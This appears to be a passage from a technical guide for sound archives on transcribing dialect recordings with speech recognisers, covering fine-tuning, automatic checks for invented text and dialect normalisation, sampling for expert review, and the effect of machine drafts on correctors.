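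Training on translations has the same effect, which is fine if the archive wants translations. Akeret trained on up to 1,367 hours of Swiss German broadcasts and other recordings, mostly with Standard German subtitles. WER fell only from 28.6% to 25.6%, and all of that improvement came from the first 785 hours. Poor subtitles made the transcripts less accurate. When he added 81 hours of television series, some with credits and sound descriptions mixed into the text, WER rose by 2.9 percentage points on a 200-sentence sample. When he later added 99 hours of dialect films with cleaner subtitles, it fell by 2.3 points.

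Fine-tuning can also make a model invent more text. Akeret's first seven runs improved for a while and then broke down into loops and invented phrases. He was using LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the model's original weights W alone and trains a small correction to them:

new weights = W + (α ÷ r) × BA

B and A are two narrow tables of numbers, r is their width, and α is a setting that the developer chooses. In the early runs α ÷ r was 2, a common choice for language models. When Akeret lowered it to 0.2, the model stopped inventing text. He attributes the invented text to the old ratio, but he changed several other settings at the same time, including the number of clips per training step, so the cause isn't certain. An archive should compare how much text the model invents before and after fine-tuning, as well as its WER.

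A model that someone else fine-tuned for a related language may transcribe a dialect less accurately than the original model. For each of seven languages in a set of 19, Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned Omnilingual ASR on the other 18 and tested it on the one left out. It always did worse than before fine-tuning, by 6 to 47 percentage points, apparently because fine-tuning had erased some of what it had learned about that language. An archive with recordings in several dialects can train one model on all of them with little loss of accuracy. In the same study, a single model for all 19 languages had a WER 1 point higher on average than 19 separate models.

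All these projects had far more transcribed speech than the few hours that exist for a typical endangered language. The South Tyrolean project, with 13 hours, is the closest.

Some archives may consider asking a chatbot to correct the transcripts instead of fine-tuning a model, but a chatbot given only the text cannot check it against the audio. Whisper has the same problem when a lorry drowns out the word "staithe". The chatbot can fix a misspelled common word, but it cannot determine whether "all I growed" is a mistake or what the man said, and it may change "growed" to the standard *grew*. Such corrections could undo what Coats's fine-tuning achieved. An archive that uses them for a reading text should keep the uncorrected version.

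The table gives a starting point for each use. The archive should still test at least two models on its own tapes.

| | Search index | Text for readers | Linguistic record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the text | Standard | Standard, labelled as a translation | Dialect grammar and words, in one agreed spelling |
| Acceptable errors | Tidied grammar, missing hesitations | Changed wording with the same meaning | Marked gaps, visible misspellings |
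| Unacceptable errors | Lost names and places | Invented or reversed statements | Standard forms that replace dialect ones |
| Model to try first | Text-generating decoder, without further training | Text-generating decoder, fine-tuned on good translations if they exist | CTC model, or any model fine-tuned on faithful dialect transcripts |
| What to measure | Share of names found in a sample | Errors of meaning against a standard reference | Share of listed dialect forms kept, and CER against a dialect reference |

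## Automatic checks that need no speaker of the dialect

Few archives can check 1,000 hours of transcripts by ear, but software can scan them all and flag suspicious segments. An archivist can run these checks without knowing the dialect, and can often act on the results without knowing it either. For example, anyone can hear that a flagged segment contains only tape hiss.

The best evidence on how well these checks work comes from *HALAS*, the dataset of invented text that people labelled by ear. *HALAS* ran seven models on 119 hours of English earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors, and kept the segments on which the models disagreed most. Two annotators listened to each segment and marked the invented words, and a third settled disputes. Depending on the model, 21% to 44% of outputs for the final 3,611 segments contained invented text. The rates are this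 high because *HALAS* selected difficult segments, so they don't show how often models invent text when transcribing ordinary speech.

*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) used this dataset to test simple checks one at a time on the output of Whisper large-v3. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a check rates a randomly chosen output with invented text as more suspicious than a randomly chosen output without it. Random guessing would score 50%.

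| Check | AUC |
|---|---|
| Characters per second | 68.2% |
| How unlikely a language model finds the text | 66.0% |
| How well the text lines up with the audio | 60.8% |
| Known stock phrases | 53.8% |
| Repeated five-word phrases | 50.3% |

No check in the table is good enough to use alone. The last two should be more useful on uncut archive tapes, though, because these have plenty of silence, which causes both loops and stock phrases. The annotators had removed segments without speech, and few of the remaining outputs contained loops.

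### Text where nobody is speaking

The easiest check to run uses a voice activity detector, a small program that estimates from moment to moment whether anyone is speaking. The archive flags every segment that has text but no detected speech.

Barański and colleagues tested this on speech recordings with other sounds added. Without any filter, they detected invented text in 21.3% of Whisper's transcripts. When a speech detector called SileroVAD first removed everything but the speech, this fell to 0.2%, and the word error rate (WER) fell from 105% to 8%. An older detector, WebRTC, only reduced the share of transcripts with invented text to 12.5%.

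Removing silence is riskier with old tapes because the detector may also remove faint speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of eleven dictation systems, found that much of the difference in how well they transcribed whispered words depended on how the app detected speech and dropped audio before the model ran. The speech of an elderly person sitting far from the microphone could be lost in the same way. An archive should therefore keep all the audio and use the detector only to flag segments.

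The same program can also flag segments with speech but no text. This would find a dropped passage if it is long enough to leave a noticeable gap. The program can't find words that the model invents while someone is talking, or normalisation such as *koa* becoming *kein*, because the segment has both speech and text in either case.

Whisper has built-in filters that discard text when the model detects no speech, has low confidence or repeats itself, but archives shouldn't assume that these are on. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program that many companies use to run models on their servers, offers none of them. An archive that uses an outside service should ask which filters are on.

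### Too much text or too little

People speak at a fairly steady rate, so the number of characters per second in a transcript should stay within limits. Checking this rate finds dropped passages and short inventions that replace long stretches of speech, such as "Thank you" as the whole transcript of 20 seconds of talk, which comes to only 0.45 characters per second. It also finds loops, such as a hundred copies of *emiti* in a ten-second clip, which come to about 60, far too many.

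Checking the rate doesn't help detect normalisation. *Mia ham koa Geld ned ghabt* and *Wir haben kein Geld gehabt* both have 26 characters, counting spaces, so the rate is the same for both. The check also misses an invented phrase of about the right length.

The limits have to fit the material. *Granary* (2025), which describes a training dataset for 25 European languages, sets them separately for each language and source. An archive could also compare each segment with others by the same speaker, since a rate that is normal for a slow talker might be suspicious for a faster one.

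Software can also check how long each word lasts. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports testing its model on the recordings in which Koenecke and colleagues had found invented text. The model produced no harmful inventions, but it got stuck in loops on 10 recordings. The team removed the loops by deleting every word time-stamped as shorter than 50 milliseconds, which is too short for almost any real word. This works only if the time stamps are accurate.

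### Repeated phrases

Loops are easy to find by counting repeats. *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio* (2026), a study of police radio in Baltimore and Chicago, discards a transcript if a phrase of five to eight words occurs more than eight times in a row. A stricter limit catches more loops but also more real repetition. Dialect collections contain many work songs, prayers and counting games that repeat phrases, so someone should listen to the recording before deleting anything.

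A repetition check finds loops but almost no other errors. Its AUC on the earnings calls was 50.3%, no better than chance, because only 18 of large-v3's 3,611 outputs contained a loop. But in transcripts of Barański and colleagues' padded recordings, loops accounted for most of the invented text.

### The wrong script or language

Rahman (2026), in *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, proposes a measure that needs no human transcript:

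script fidelity rate = characters in the expected script ÷ all characters

The count leaves out spaces and punctuation. Rahman calculated the script fidelity rate for ten models on ten languages. It was below 10% for 21 of the 100 combinations and above 90% for 67, so most results are easy to interpret. Twenty of the 21 failures came from versions of Whisper. Whisper large-v2, for example, wrote Bengali speech in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. An archive could tell from the WER of 113% that the transcript was bad, but it would need the script fidelity rate, which was 0.7%, to tell that the model had used the wrong script.

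This error can be easy to fix. Gemma 4, a Google model that follows written instructions, had an average rate of 71.2%, which rose to 97.7% when Rahman named the language and script in the instructions.

However, a high rate guarantees very little. The smallest Whisper model had a rate of 99.2% on Somali and a WER of 458%, because it produced endless loops in the right alphabet. Bavarian and Standard German also share an alphabet, so a transcript completely normalised to Standard German gets 100%. The check is more useful if the dialect spelling has letters that the standard language lacks, as with Pashto. If a Bavarian spelling uses *å*, a long transcript without any is probably in Standard German.

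Software can also identify the spoken language from the audio. Sullivan and Abdul-Mageed (2025), in *On Barriers to Archival Audio Processing*, tested this on 484 radio recordings in 20 languages from UNESCO's archive, part of a collection from 1952 to 1980. Whisper large-v3 identified the language correctly for 91.3% of them and Meta's MMS for 71.9%. This suggests that Whisper can identify the language of old broadcasts, but the test covered languages, not dialects.

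A mismatch between the expected and detected language can mean that the tape is mislabelled, the speaker switches languages, or the speaker has a strong dialect. *Granary* reports that discarding mismatched recordings improved the trained model. An archive that copied this rule could throw out the recordings furthest from the standard language, which are the ones linguists most want.

Checking the language of the transcript is still worthwhile for newer recognisers built on large language models. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unintended translation among their typical failures. The check will detect a Bavarian interview translated into English, but not one translated into German.

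### Known stock phrases

Checking transcripts against a list of stock phrases seems likely to work well. In *HALAS*, the ten most common phrases accounted for 55% of a model's inventions on average, and the 30 most common for 75%. Thirteen phrases appeared in the inventions of all seven models.

But these thirteen stock phrases include "you", "okay", "thank you", "good" and "the", which people say all the time. When Jasiński and colleagues' program flagged a stock phrase only if the human transcript lacked it, the AUC was 77.6%. Without a human transcript, it was 53.8%.

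Barański and colleagues therefore kept only phrases that are rare in ordinary English. They kept "thanks for watching" but removed "thank you", even though it made up a quarter of what Whisper invented for audio without speech. An archive can catch some of the invented phrases missing from the list by combining checks. For example, "thank you" is normal at the end of an interview but suspicious in a segment where the detector finds no voice.

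Another way to confirm that a phrase in the transcript was never spoken is forced alignment, in which software matches each sound of the text to a stretch of audio. If the sounds fit badly, or a vowel would have to last two seconds, the phrase is probably invented. This check could raise many false alarms on dialect recordings, because the software was trained on standard speech.

### Moving the segment boundaries

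Invented text tends to change when the audio around it changes. When Barański and colleagues changed the length of recordings without speech, Whisper's invented text matched its output for the original recording in only 18% to 31% of cases. The transcript of speech that the model recognises well should stay much the same wherever the recording is cut.

An archive can find likely errors by transcribing a tape twice, with every segment boundary ten seconds later the second time, and flagging passages that change completely. The boundaries have to move because Whisper gives identical text for identical segments when random sampling is turned off. The check doubles the computing time. It also misses some stock phrases, since Whisper may output "thank you" for the same silence in both runs.

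Moving the boundaries will leave most normalised words unchanged. A new boundary might occasionally change the preceding words enough to produce *koa*, but usually both runs will contain *kein*.

### Comparing the text with the sounds

An archive can check a transcript by comparing it with the output of a CTC model, or of a recogniser that outputs individual speech sounds, on the same recording. If Whisper outputs "Thank you" and the CTC model outputs "ript oshen jumpa", the two share almost no sounds, and someone should listen to the recording.

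Comparing the two recognisers' transcripts is also the most promising simple check for normalisation. Where Whisper has *kein* and the second recogniser has *koa*, the difference is evidence that Whisper normalised the word. But the second recogniser also makes many mistakes. On the Bavarian stories, the larger XLS-R model's output was about as far from the dialect reference as the Standard German reference was, so its errors would produce roughly as many differences as normalisation does.

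A recogniser without a text-generating decoder can also normalise speech. *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language* (2024) examined the 20 most common mistakes that children made in English. A model trained on standard text may "correct" these mistakes, as it may dialect forms. Whisper corrected 26% of them, and a version of XLS-R corrected 22.9%. The model that the team designed to preserve mistakes still corrected 15%.

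An archive can reduce the effect of this noise by looking for patterns across a whole collection. A single *koa* against *kein* could be an accident, but 300 could not. The archive can list the most frequent pairs and ask someone who knows the dialect which are real, or check them in an old grammar. Nobody seems to have measured how much normalisation this would find.

### Agreement between models

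Many archives will want to run two good models and trust the text wherever they agree. This works well with children's speech. *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (2026) compared an ordinary Whisper model with a fine-tuned one. In Dutch dialogues, the outputs that were identical in both models and that a language model had also judged reliable made up 40.5% of the material and had a WER of 1.5%.

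The same method can fail badly with a dialect. Here is an illustrative example with made-up numbers. A recording contains 100 dialect words. Model A standardises 90 of them and model B standardises 85, and for 80 words both choose the same standard form. Assume that whenever both standardise a word they choose the same form, and that when both keep a dialect word they spell it the same way:

| Output | Words | Is A wrong? | Do the models disagree? |
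|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the same standard word | 80 | Yes | No |
| Only A gives a standard word | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Only B gives a standard word | 5 | No | Yes |
| Both keep the dialect word | 5 | No | No |

Checking only the words where the models disagree would find just 10 of A's 90 errors. The models agree on 85 words, and 80 of those (94%) are wrong. Where they disagree, A is wrong on 10 of 15 words (67%). In this example, a word from A is more likely to be wrong when the models agree on it.

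This can happen even if the models share no training data. If they standardised words independently, both would still standardise about 76 words in 100 (0.90 × 0.85 × 100). The overlap is large because both models standardise most words and a dialect word usually has one obvious standard equivalent.

Invented text is different on both counts. If two models each invent text in 1% of segments, independently of each other, both will do so in only one segment in 10,000, and even then the words would have to match. Real models aren't independent, since the same silence can set off both, and the shared phrases in *HALAS* show that they sometimes invent the same thing. Disagreement should still expose most longer inventions. (The dataset can't show how often all seven models make the same mistake, because its creators selected segments by disagreement.)

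Adding more models may not help with dialects. *Beyond Word Error Rate* reports that all eleven systems tested made some of the same errors on Saudi and Emirati Arabic. Large language models' errors also tend to coincide, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

### Confidence scores, and a warning from Benin

Most models can report a confidence score, the probability they assign to their own output. For a whole segment, developers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities:

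average log-probability = [log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)] ÷ n

The police radio study discards any transcript that scores below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token. Low scores point to noise and difficult words, but an archive also needs to know whether a high score means the text is right.

The clearest evidence comes from Fongbe, a language with about 2.2 million speakers, mostly in Benin. Fongbe uses tone to tell words apart and marks it in writing with accents. In *From Speech to Text Corpora*, Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026) assembled 12.3 hours of transcribed Fongbe and used the training portion, just under six hours, to fine-tune a small MMS model, which is a type of CTC model. On a standard benchmark of people reading aloud, the fine-tuned model had a word error rate (WER) of 9.48%, tone marks included, compared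 with 44.04% for a system from 2016 and 23.7% for the MMS model without the team's fine-tuning.

The team then ran the model on 24.9 hours of Fongbe from YouTube, including language lessons and music. The model's mean confidence was 0.84, and 81% of segments scored above 0.7. Native speakers rated 50 random segments from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (perfect). The mean rating was 36.5, and only 20% of segments reached 60, the level the team considered acceptable.

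For Hausa, a West African language with more than 80 million speakers and no tone marks in its ordinary spelling, they used a small Whisper model that a Nigerian government centre had already fine-tuned. Its confidence was lower, but its transcripts were better:

| | Fongbe | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube audio | 24.9 hours | 20.6 hours |
| Mean confidence | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Segments with confidence above 0.7 | 81% | 65% |
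| Mean rating by native speakers | 36.5 | 57.4 |
| Segments rated acceptable | 20% | 60% |

Adjovi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to wrong tone marks, which leave the text looking plausible but change its meaning. Dialect archives face a similar problem, because the details that matter most to them are also small.

The comparison is limited because the two models are of different types, so their scores aren't on the same scale, and the videos differ too. The team also doesn't report whether Fongbe segments with higher confidence got better ratings. Confidence might still be useful for ranking one model's segments, but neither the benchmark result nor the high average confidence indicated that four segments in five would be unacceptable. A check of the text's language didn't indicate this either, since it gave the expected answer for 94% of the Fongbe segments.

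The right threshold also varies by language. *Beyond WER* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) measured Whisper's confidence on about ten minutes of speech in each of 20 languages. Confidence rose with the amount of training data, which ranged from 21 hours for Basque to more than 13,000 for German. A threshold that suits German would therefore flag too much of a Basque transcript.

Whisper processes Bavarian as German, so it can be confident in a wrong standard German word and give the correct dialect word a low score. If it gives the standard German *kein* 50 times the score of the Bavarian *koa*, and there are no other candidates, its confidence is 50/51, or 98%, in *kein* and 2% in *koa*. An archive that removed low-confidence words would keep the normalised words and delete some of the dialect words that Whisper had transcribed correctly.

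### Detectors that use the model's internal numbers

Researchers have also trained detectors for invented text. They measure them by precision, the share of flagged outputs that really contain invented text, and recall, the share of outputs with invented text that the detector flags. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

These are results for Whisper large-v3 from *HALAS* and from Jasiński and colleagues:

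| Detector | Needs a human transcript | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own scores for confidence, repetition and no speech | No | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, reading the text alone | No | 32.8% |
| Several text checks combined | No | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, comparing the text with a reference | Yes | 40.7% |
| Decoder's numbers at the end of the text, one layer | No | 53.1% |
| Decoder's numbers at the end of the text, three layers | No | 56.1% |
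| Decoder's numbers throughout the text | No | 62.1% |

The detectors that use the decoder's internal numbers did best, even though they never saw the correct transcript. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found signs of invented text in the encoder too. Large-v3 had invented text for 87% of non-speech recordings, and adjusting the encoder's numbers cut that to 27%.

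The last detector in the table has a recall of 66.7% and a precision of 58.1%. Given these figures and its overall accuracy, it must also flag about 8.5% of clean outputs. Suppose it did equally well on an archive with 120,000 segments, 1,200 of them with invented text. It would flag 800 of those, along with about 10,000 clean segments. Precision would fall to about 7%, because invented text is much rarer in the archive than in the test. Listening to everything it flagged would take about 90 hours, compared with 1,000 for the whole collection, and would still miss a third of the inventions. Short additions are especially hard to catch. The 12% of inventions that every type of detector in the study missed were almost all single words such as "was" or "the".

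Another group of detectors uses attention, the numbers that determine how much each part of the audio and the earlier text influences the next word. When a model transcribes correctly, some of its attention moves steadily forward through the recording. When it invents text, this attention often returns to the beginning. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, trained detectors on these patterns using 40,000 European Parliament recordings in four languages. For a model called Voxtral, the best detector had an F1 of 64% on new Parliament recordings, compared with 42% for a simple measure of the model's uncertainty.

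The gains didn't always carry over to other audio. On noisy telephone calls, the detectors for Qwen2-Audio flagged 67% to 79% of outputs, although only about 21% contained invented text according to the team's automatic labels. The simple uncertainty measures did better on these calls, which probably resemble old field recordings more than parliamentary speeches do.

Detectors trained on transcription also failed on translation, flagging 84% to 90% of the translations in a test where the team had labelled only the worst 5% as hallucinated. A model that turns Bavarian into Standard German partly transcribes and partly translates, so a detector might flag good standard text as invented or miss text that really is invented. An archive would have to test this on its own tapes.

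### Estimating errors without a reference

A different approach is to ask how the transcript would sound if someone read it aloud. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Read What You Hear*, do this with a text-to-speech model, which normally turns text into speech. Their method, READ, divides the recording into short units of sound and calculates how likely the model would be to produce each one from the transcript:

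READ = −Σ log P(sound unit t | transcript, earlier sound units)

A high value means that the text and the audio don't match, and a jump in the value shows where they diverge. In terms of Bayes' rule, READ estimates how well the audio fits the words and ignores how common the words are. This suits a dialect, because common words bias a model towards the standard language.

Li and colleagues had Whisper large-v3 produce five candidate transcripts for each recording and used READ to choose among them. On English telephone conversations, this lowered the WER from 15.0% to 11.9%. On clear audiobooks, the WER fell only slightly, from 2.06% to 1.91%.

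They tested READ only on English and on speech that mixes Mandarin with English. A German text-to-speech model might mispronounce the Bavarian word *koa*, and could then rate the correct transcript as a poor match. READ also compares only the candidates it receives, so if all five contain *kein*, the best of them is still wrong. An archive could supply its own candidates by swapping in known dialect forms, but this would need testing.

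In *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025) estimate the WER itself, using a program trained on two inputs. The first is how similar the recording and the transcript are in meaning, according to a model that represents speech and text in the same way. The second is how much the transcript differs from that of a strong second recogniser. They tested the method on more than 40 models, all in English.

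The estimates were often close, but some were far off. Whisper large-v3 had an estimated WER of 12.0% on medical consultations, but its true WER was 18.7%. Nvidia's Canary model had an estimated WER of 12.1% on accented speeches in the European Parliament, but its true WER was 23.2%. An archive with unusual speakers could easily underestimate its transcripts' error rate by half.

Dialects create a more basic problem, because the method depends mostly on agreement between models. When Waheed and colleagues left out the similarity in meaning, the accuracy of the estimates barely changed, but when they left out the second recogniser, the average error tripled. In the example with 100 dialect words, A and B differ on only 15, so an estimate based on agreement might be near 15%, while A's WER against a dialect reference is 90%. Similarity in meaning wouldn't correct the estimate, because the standard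 words mean the same as the dialect words.

### What to do with the results

These checks find much of the invented text but very little dialect normalisation. Most look for text that is odd in itself, doesn't fit the amount of speech, or differs from what another model would produce. Invented text often fails at least one of these tests. A normalised word is fluent, takes up about the right amount of time, corresponds to a word the speaker said, and is probably what another model would output too. Only comparing it with the recorded sounds can expose it, and recognisers aren't yet accurate enough on dialects to do this reliably.

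A study of speech that mixes English and Yoruba, also called *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about sorting errors automatically. The sorting could separate loops and other failures of text generation from ordinary misrecognition, but it couldn't tell a flawed transcript from a fluent translation or paraphrase. The study recommends using human judgment or checking the language of the output to make that distinction, but a language check doesn't help when the dialect and the standard count as the same language.

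The table lists a suggested response to each kind of warning. Archive staff should first listen to about 50 flagged segments per check and adjust any limit that produces mostly false alarms.

| Check | Invented text | Dialect normalisation | What to do with a flagged segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text but no detected speech | Finds most of it in silence and noise | Misses it | Listen, and remove the text if nobody is speaking |
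| Speech but no text | Not relevant | Finds only dropped passages | Transcribe again, or mark a gap |
| Characters per second | Finds loops and very short inventions | Misses it | Compare the length of the speech with the text |
| Repeated phrases | Finds loops | Misses it | Listen for a song or prayer, otherwise transcribe again |
| Script and language | Finds output in the wrong script or language | Misses it if the alphabet is the same | Check the tape's label, set the language and run again |
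| Stock phrases | Finds subtitle credits and similar text | Misses it | Remove the phrase if nobody says it |
| Moved boundaries | Finds inventions that change | Mostly misses it | Listen, and mark the passage as uncertain |
| CTC or phonetic recogniser | Finds text with quite different sounds | Finds some, with many false alarms | Collect recurring pairs such as *kein* and *koa* |
| Agreement between models | Finds many longer inventions | Mostly misses it | Listen where models differ, but don't trust text because they agree |
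| Confidence scores | Finds some | Misses it, and may flag correct dialect words | Use the scores to decide what to check first |
| Trained detectors | Finds up to two-thirds in English tests | Untested | Listen, starting with the highest scores |
| READ | May find text that doesn't match the audio | Untested | Compare candidates, including ones with dialect forms |

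## Using the few people who know the dialect

After the automatic checks, somebody who knows the dialect still has to look for normalised words and estimate how many errors remain. If only a few elderly speakers are left, an archive might get 40 hours of one speaker's time. That could be just enough to transcribe one hour of recording, so the archive has to choose carefully what to ask the speaker to do.

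### How many segments to check

The expert should check a random sample of segments, because only that shows how often errors occur in the whole collection. The expert should also check some of the segments that the automatic checks flagged, because this finds more errors per hour of listening. The archive can't use the flagged segments to estimate the overall error rate, since they contain more errors than the collection as a whole.

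A purely random sample could easily miss the one speaker with a poor microphone. It is better to divide the collection into groups by speaker, decade and sound quality, draw random segments from each group, and weight the results by the size of the group:

overall rate = Σ (segments in group ÷ segments in collection) × (bad segments found ÷ segments checked)

Suppose 90,000 segments are clear and 30,000 are full of hiss. The expert checks 100 of each and finds invented text in 2 clear segments and 12 hissy ones. Weighting each rate by its share of the collection gives an estimated overall rate of 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 12% = 4.5%. Counting 14 bad segments in 200 would give 7%, which is too high because hissy segments make up half the sample but only a quarter of the collection.

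Invented text is rare enough that a small sample often contains none. If a share p of segments has invented text, the chance that n random segments all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one segment with invented text, n must be at least log 0.05 ÷ log (1 − p).

| Segments with invented text | Chance that a sample of 50 is clean | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
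|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

Checking 299 segments at two minutes each takes about ten hours. If all of them are clean, the archive can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the segments in the collection are bad, but a collection of 120,000 could still contain more than 1,000 bad ones.

These figures hold only if the segments are independent, and segments from one tape aren't, because they share a speaker, a room and a machine. The usual correction is to divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of segments per tape and ρ measures how similar segments from the same tape are, from 0 to 1. With 100 segments from each of three tapes and a ρ of only 0.05, the 300 segments give only about as much information as 50 independent ones, so it is much better to use one segment from each of 300 tapes.

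A small sample can be enough to decide how transcripts should be used. When native speakers found 10 of 50 Fongbe segments acceptable, the 95% confidence interval for the true share was about 11% to 33% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). Even at 33%, most segments would be unacceptable, so the transcripts need checking before publication. Normalisation, the replacement of dialect words with standard ones, is also common enough to measure this way. If a model has standardised 38 of 50 dialect words, the interval is 63% to 86%, which is too high for a linguist to rely on counts of forms in the transcripts.

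The archive can include flagged segments in its estimate if it treats them as a separate group. Suppose the automatic checks flag 10,800 of 120,000 segments. The expert checks 100 flagged segments and finds invented text in 7, and checks 300 unflagged segments and finds it in 1. That suggests about 760 bad segments among the flagged and 360 among the rest. But the second figure is based on only one bad segment, and its 95% interval runs from about 60 to 2,000. An archive that checked only flagged segments could not estimate how many errors the flags had missed.

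### Transcribing from the audio or correcting a draft

The expert can transcribe a segment from the audio alone or correct the machine's version, which is called draft correction. A draft saves typing but influences what people write. Levit, Huang and colleagues warned in *Don't Count on ASR to Transcribe for You* (2017) that showing transcribers the machine's version biases the reference transcripts that engineers use to measure progress.

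The danger of overlooking an error is probably greater with a dialect. Somebody who hears *koa* and reads *kein* understands the same word both times and has no reason to stop. Dialect speakers are also used to reading the standard language, so *kein* looks right even to those who would never say it.

Suppose a draft of 1,000 words contains 200 normalised words and no other errors, and the corrector restores 120 of them. If the archive then scores the draft against the corrected text, it gets a word error rate (WER) of 12%, although the true rate is 20%. The other 80 words are still wrong in the corrected text, and readers will assume that a dialect speaker has approved them.

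Some evidence suggests that careful correctors avoid this bias. In *Beyond Aggregate WER*, Kellert, Harish and colleagues (2026) had people proficient in Spanish and English correct Zoom's automatic transcripts of online Spanish lessons. Other people transcribed a small part of the audio without seeing any draft. The two sets agreed closely, and the team concluded that correction had introduced no systematic differences. But Zoom got 36% of words wrong on the lessons used for testing, so the correctors would soon have learned not to trust the drafts. They were also told to keep learners' mistakes, and both languages have a settled spelling. The bias is harder to avoid when a draft reads fluently but replaces dialect forms with standard ones.

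Agreement between several correctors doesn't rule out bias if they all started from the same draft. For *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022), three transcribers independently corrected one machine transcript of ten hours of interviews, and the researchers estimated a human error rate from the differences between the corrected versions. That estimate would not include a mistake that all three left in place.

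The safest rule is for the expert to transcribe from audio alone when the transcript will serve as a reference, and to correct machine drafts for the bulk of the work. When correcting a draft, the expert should listen to each segment before reading the text. Levit and colleagues suggest having one group write transcripts and a different group judge them. An archive with a single expert can borrow part of this idea by playing a word and offering *koa* and *kein* in random order, without saying which one the machine produced.

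Correctors also need to be able to pause the recording. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested live correction of captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers. Twenty groups of three native German speakers corrected the captions of a ten-minute science video while it played without pauses. The WER fell from 9.3% to 6.2% on average, so two-thirds of the errors remained, even though the speech was clear Standard German and three people were correcting the captions together.

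These correctors answered an average of 4 questions about the video correctly, against 5.5 for people who had only watched, and 33 of them reported that they couldn't follow the content at all. An archive's correctors can pause and rewind, so they should catch more. But somebody concentrating on individual words may still miss a sentence that makes no sense, such as the one in which a woman who isn't hungry eats "something huge". A separate reading for meaning would help find such sentences.

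### Does a draft save time?

The most relevant experiment was on Ikema, a language of the Miyako Islands in southern Japan with about 1,300 speakers, most of them over 60. Taguchi, Takubo and Chiang (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages*, fine-tuned XLS-R, a CTC model, on part of a 6.3-hour collection, mostly recordings of one man. They then asked two people to transcribe a new five-minute recording in Japanese kana. It had 121 segments and just over three and a half minutes of speech.

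Neither annotator was a native speaker. Annotator A had worked on Ikema for 19 years, and annotator B had been learning it for less than a year. A got a blank file for the first half and the model's draft for the second, and B got them in the opposite order.

| | Without draft | With draft | Gain in speed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 11 min 36 s | 9 min 43 s | 19% | 16% |
| Annotator B | 30 min 49 s | 25 min | 23% | 19% |

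The two halves weren't matched for difficulty, but the design allows a rough correction. If the first half was harder, A's gain is too large and B's too small by the same factor, so multiplying the two cancels it out:

√(1.194 × 1.233) = 1.21

By this estimate, a draft makes the work about 21% faster if it helps both people equally. But two people and a few minutes of speech are very little to generalise from, and both annotators were allowed to have heard the recording before. The draft also mattered much less than experience, since A without a draft was more than twice as fast as B with one.

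The time saved does not measure the quality of the transcripts. The two annotators' versions differed from each other by a character error rate (CER) of 17% and a WER of 46%. The draft differed from A's version by 30% of characters and from B's by 25%, or 20% if small spelling ambiguities are ignored. Much of the disagreement came from the annotators' habits. A often left out repetitions and slips of the tongue, which B kept, and they divided the same sounds into words differently.

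In some places the machine draft was closer to the recording than either person's version. Both people wrote the ending *-tigaa*, "if", in full, where the model had *-taa*, one of the shortened forms that speakers often use. Correctors who restore the full form normalise the text, as models also do, and remove evidence of how the man spoke.

The experiment could also have shown whether the draft biased people's spelling towards its own. Each half of the recording has one transcript made with the draft and one made without it, so the two could be compared for each half, but the paper gives only the totals.

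In other trials, the gain ranged from none to threefold. At the Archive for Spoken German, Gorisch and Schmidt (2024, *Evaluating Workflows for Creating Orthographic Transcripts for Oral Corpora*) divided interviews from Hanover and Innsbruck into 32 five-minute stretches. Two assistants transcribed half of them from scratch and corrected Whisper's drafts of the rest. Correcting took as long as transcribing, though the margin of error allows for a time saving of perhaps a tenth. Over the whole project, each recorded hour took about seven hours of work. Drafts that would have been good enough for a newspaper still needed a lot of correction, because the assistants had to add every "um" that Whisper had left out and move many words to the right speaker.

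Dialect recordings from the 1960s took longer to correct. Interviews in south-western dialects that were close to monologues or had two speakers needed about two extra minutes per recorded minute, and lively talk among three or four people needed nearly nine. One assistant noted that a tape might have gone quickly because much of it was incomprehensible. The assistants had instructions to mark a passage as unintelligible after two or three attempts. This is a sensible way to save an expert's time, but a transcript corrected quickly may simply have more gaps.

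The gain was much larger for Yan-nhangu, an Australian Aboriginal language. *Linguistically Informed Tokenization Improves ASR for Underresourced Languages* (2025) reports that a linguist who knew the language well but wasn't fluent needed about five minutes to correct the machine transcript of each minute of speech, compared with roughly 15 minutes to transcribe it from scratch. The test covered only four minutes of speech, and the 15-minute figure is the linguist's estimate of how long earlier work took.

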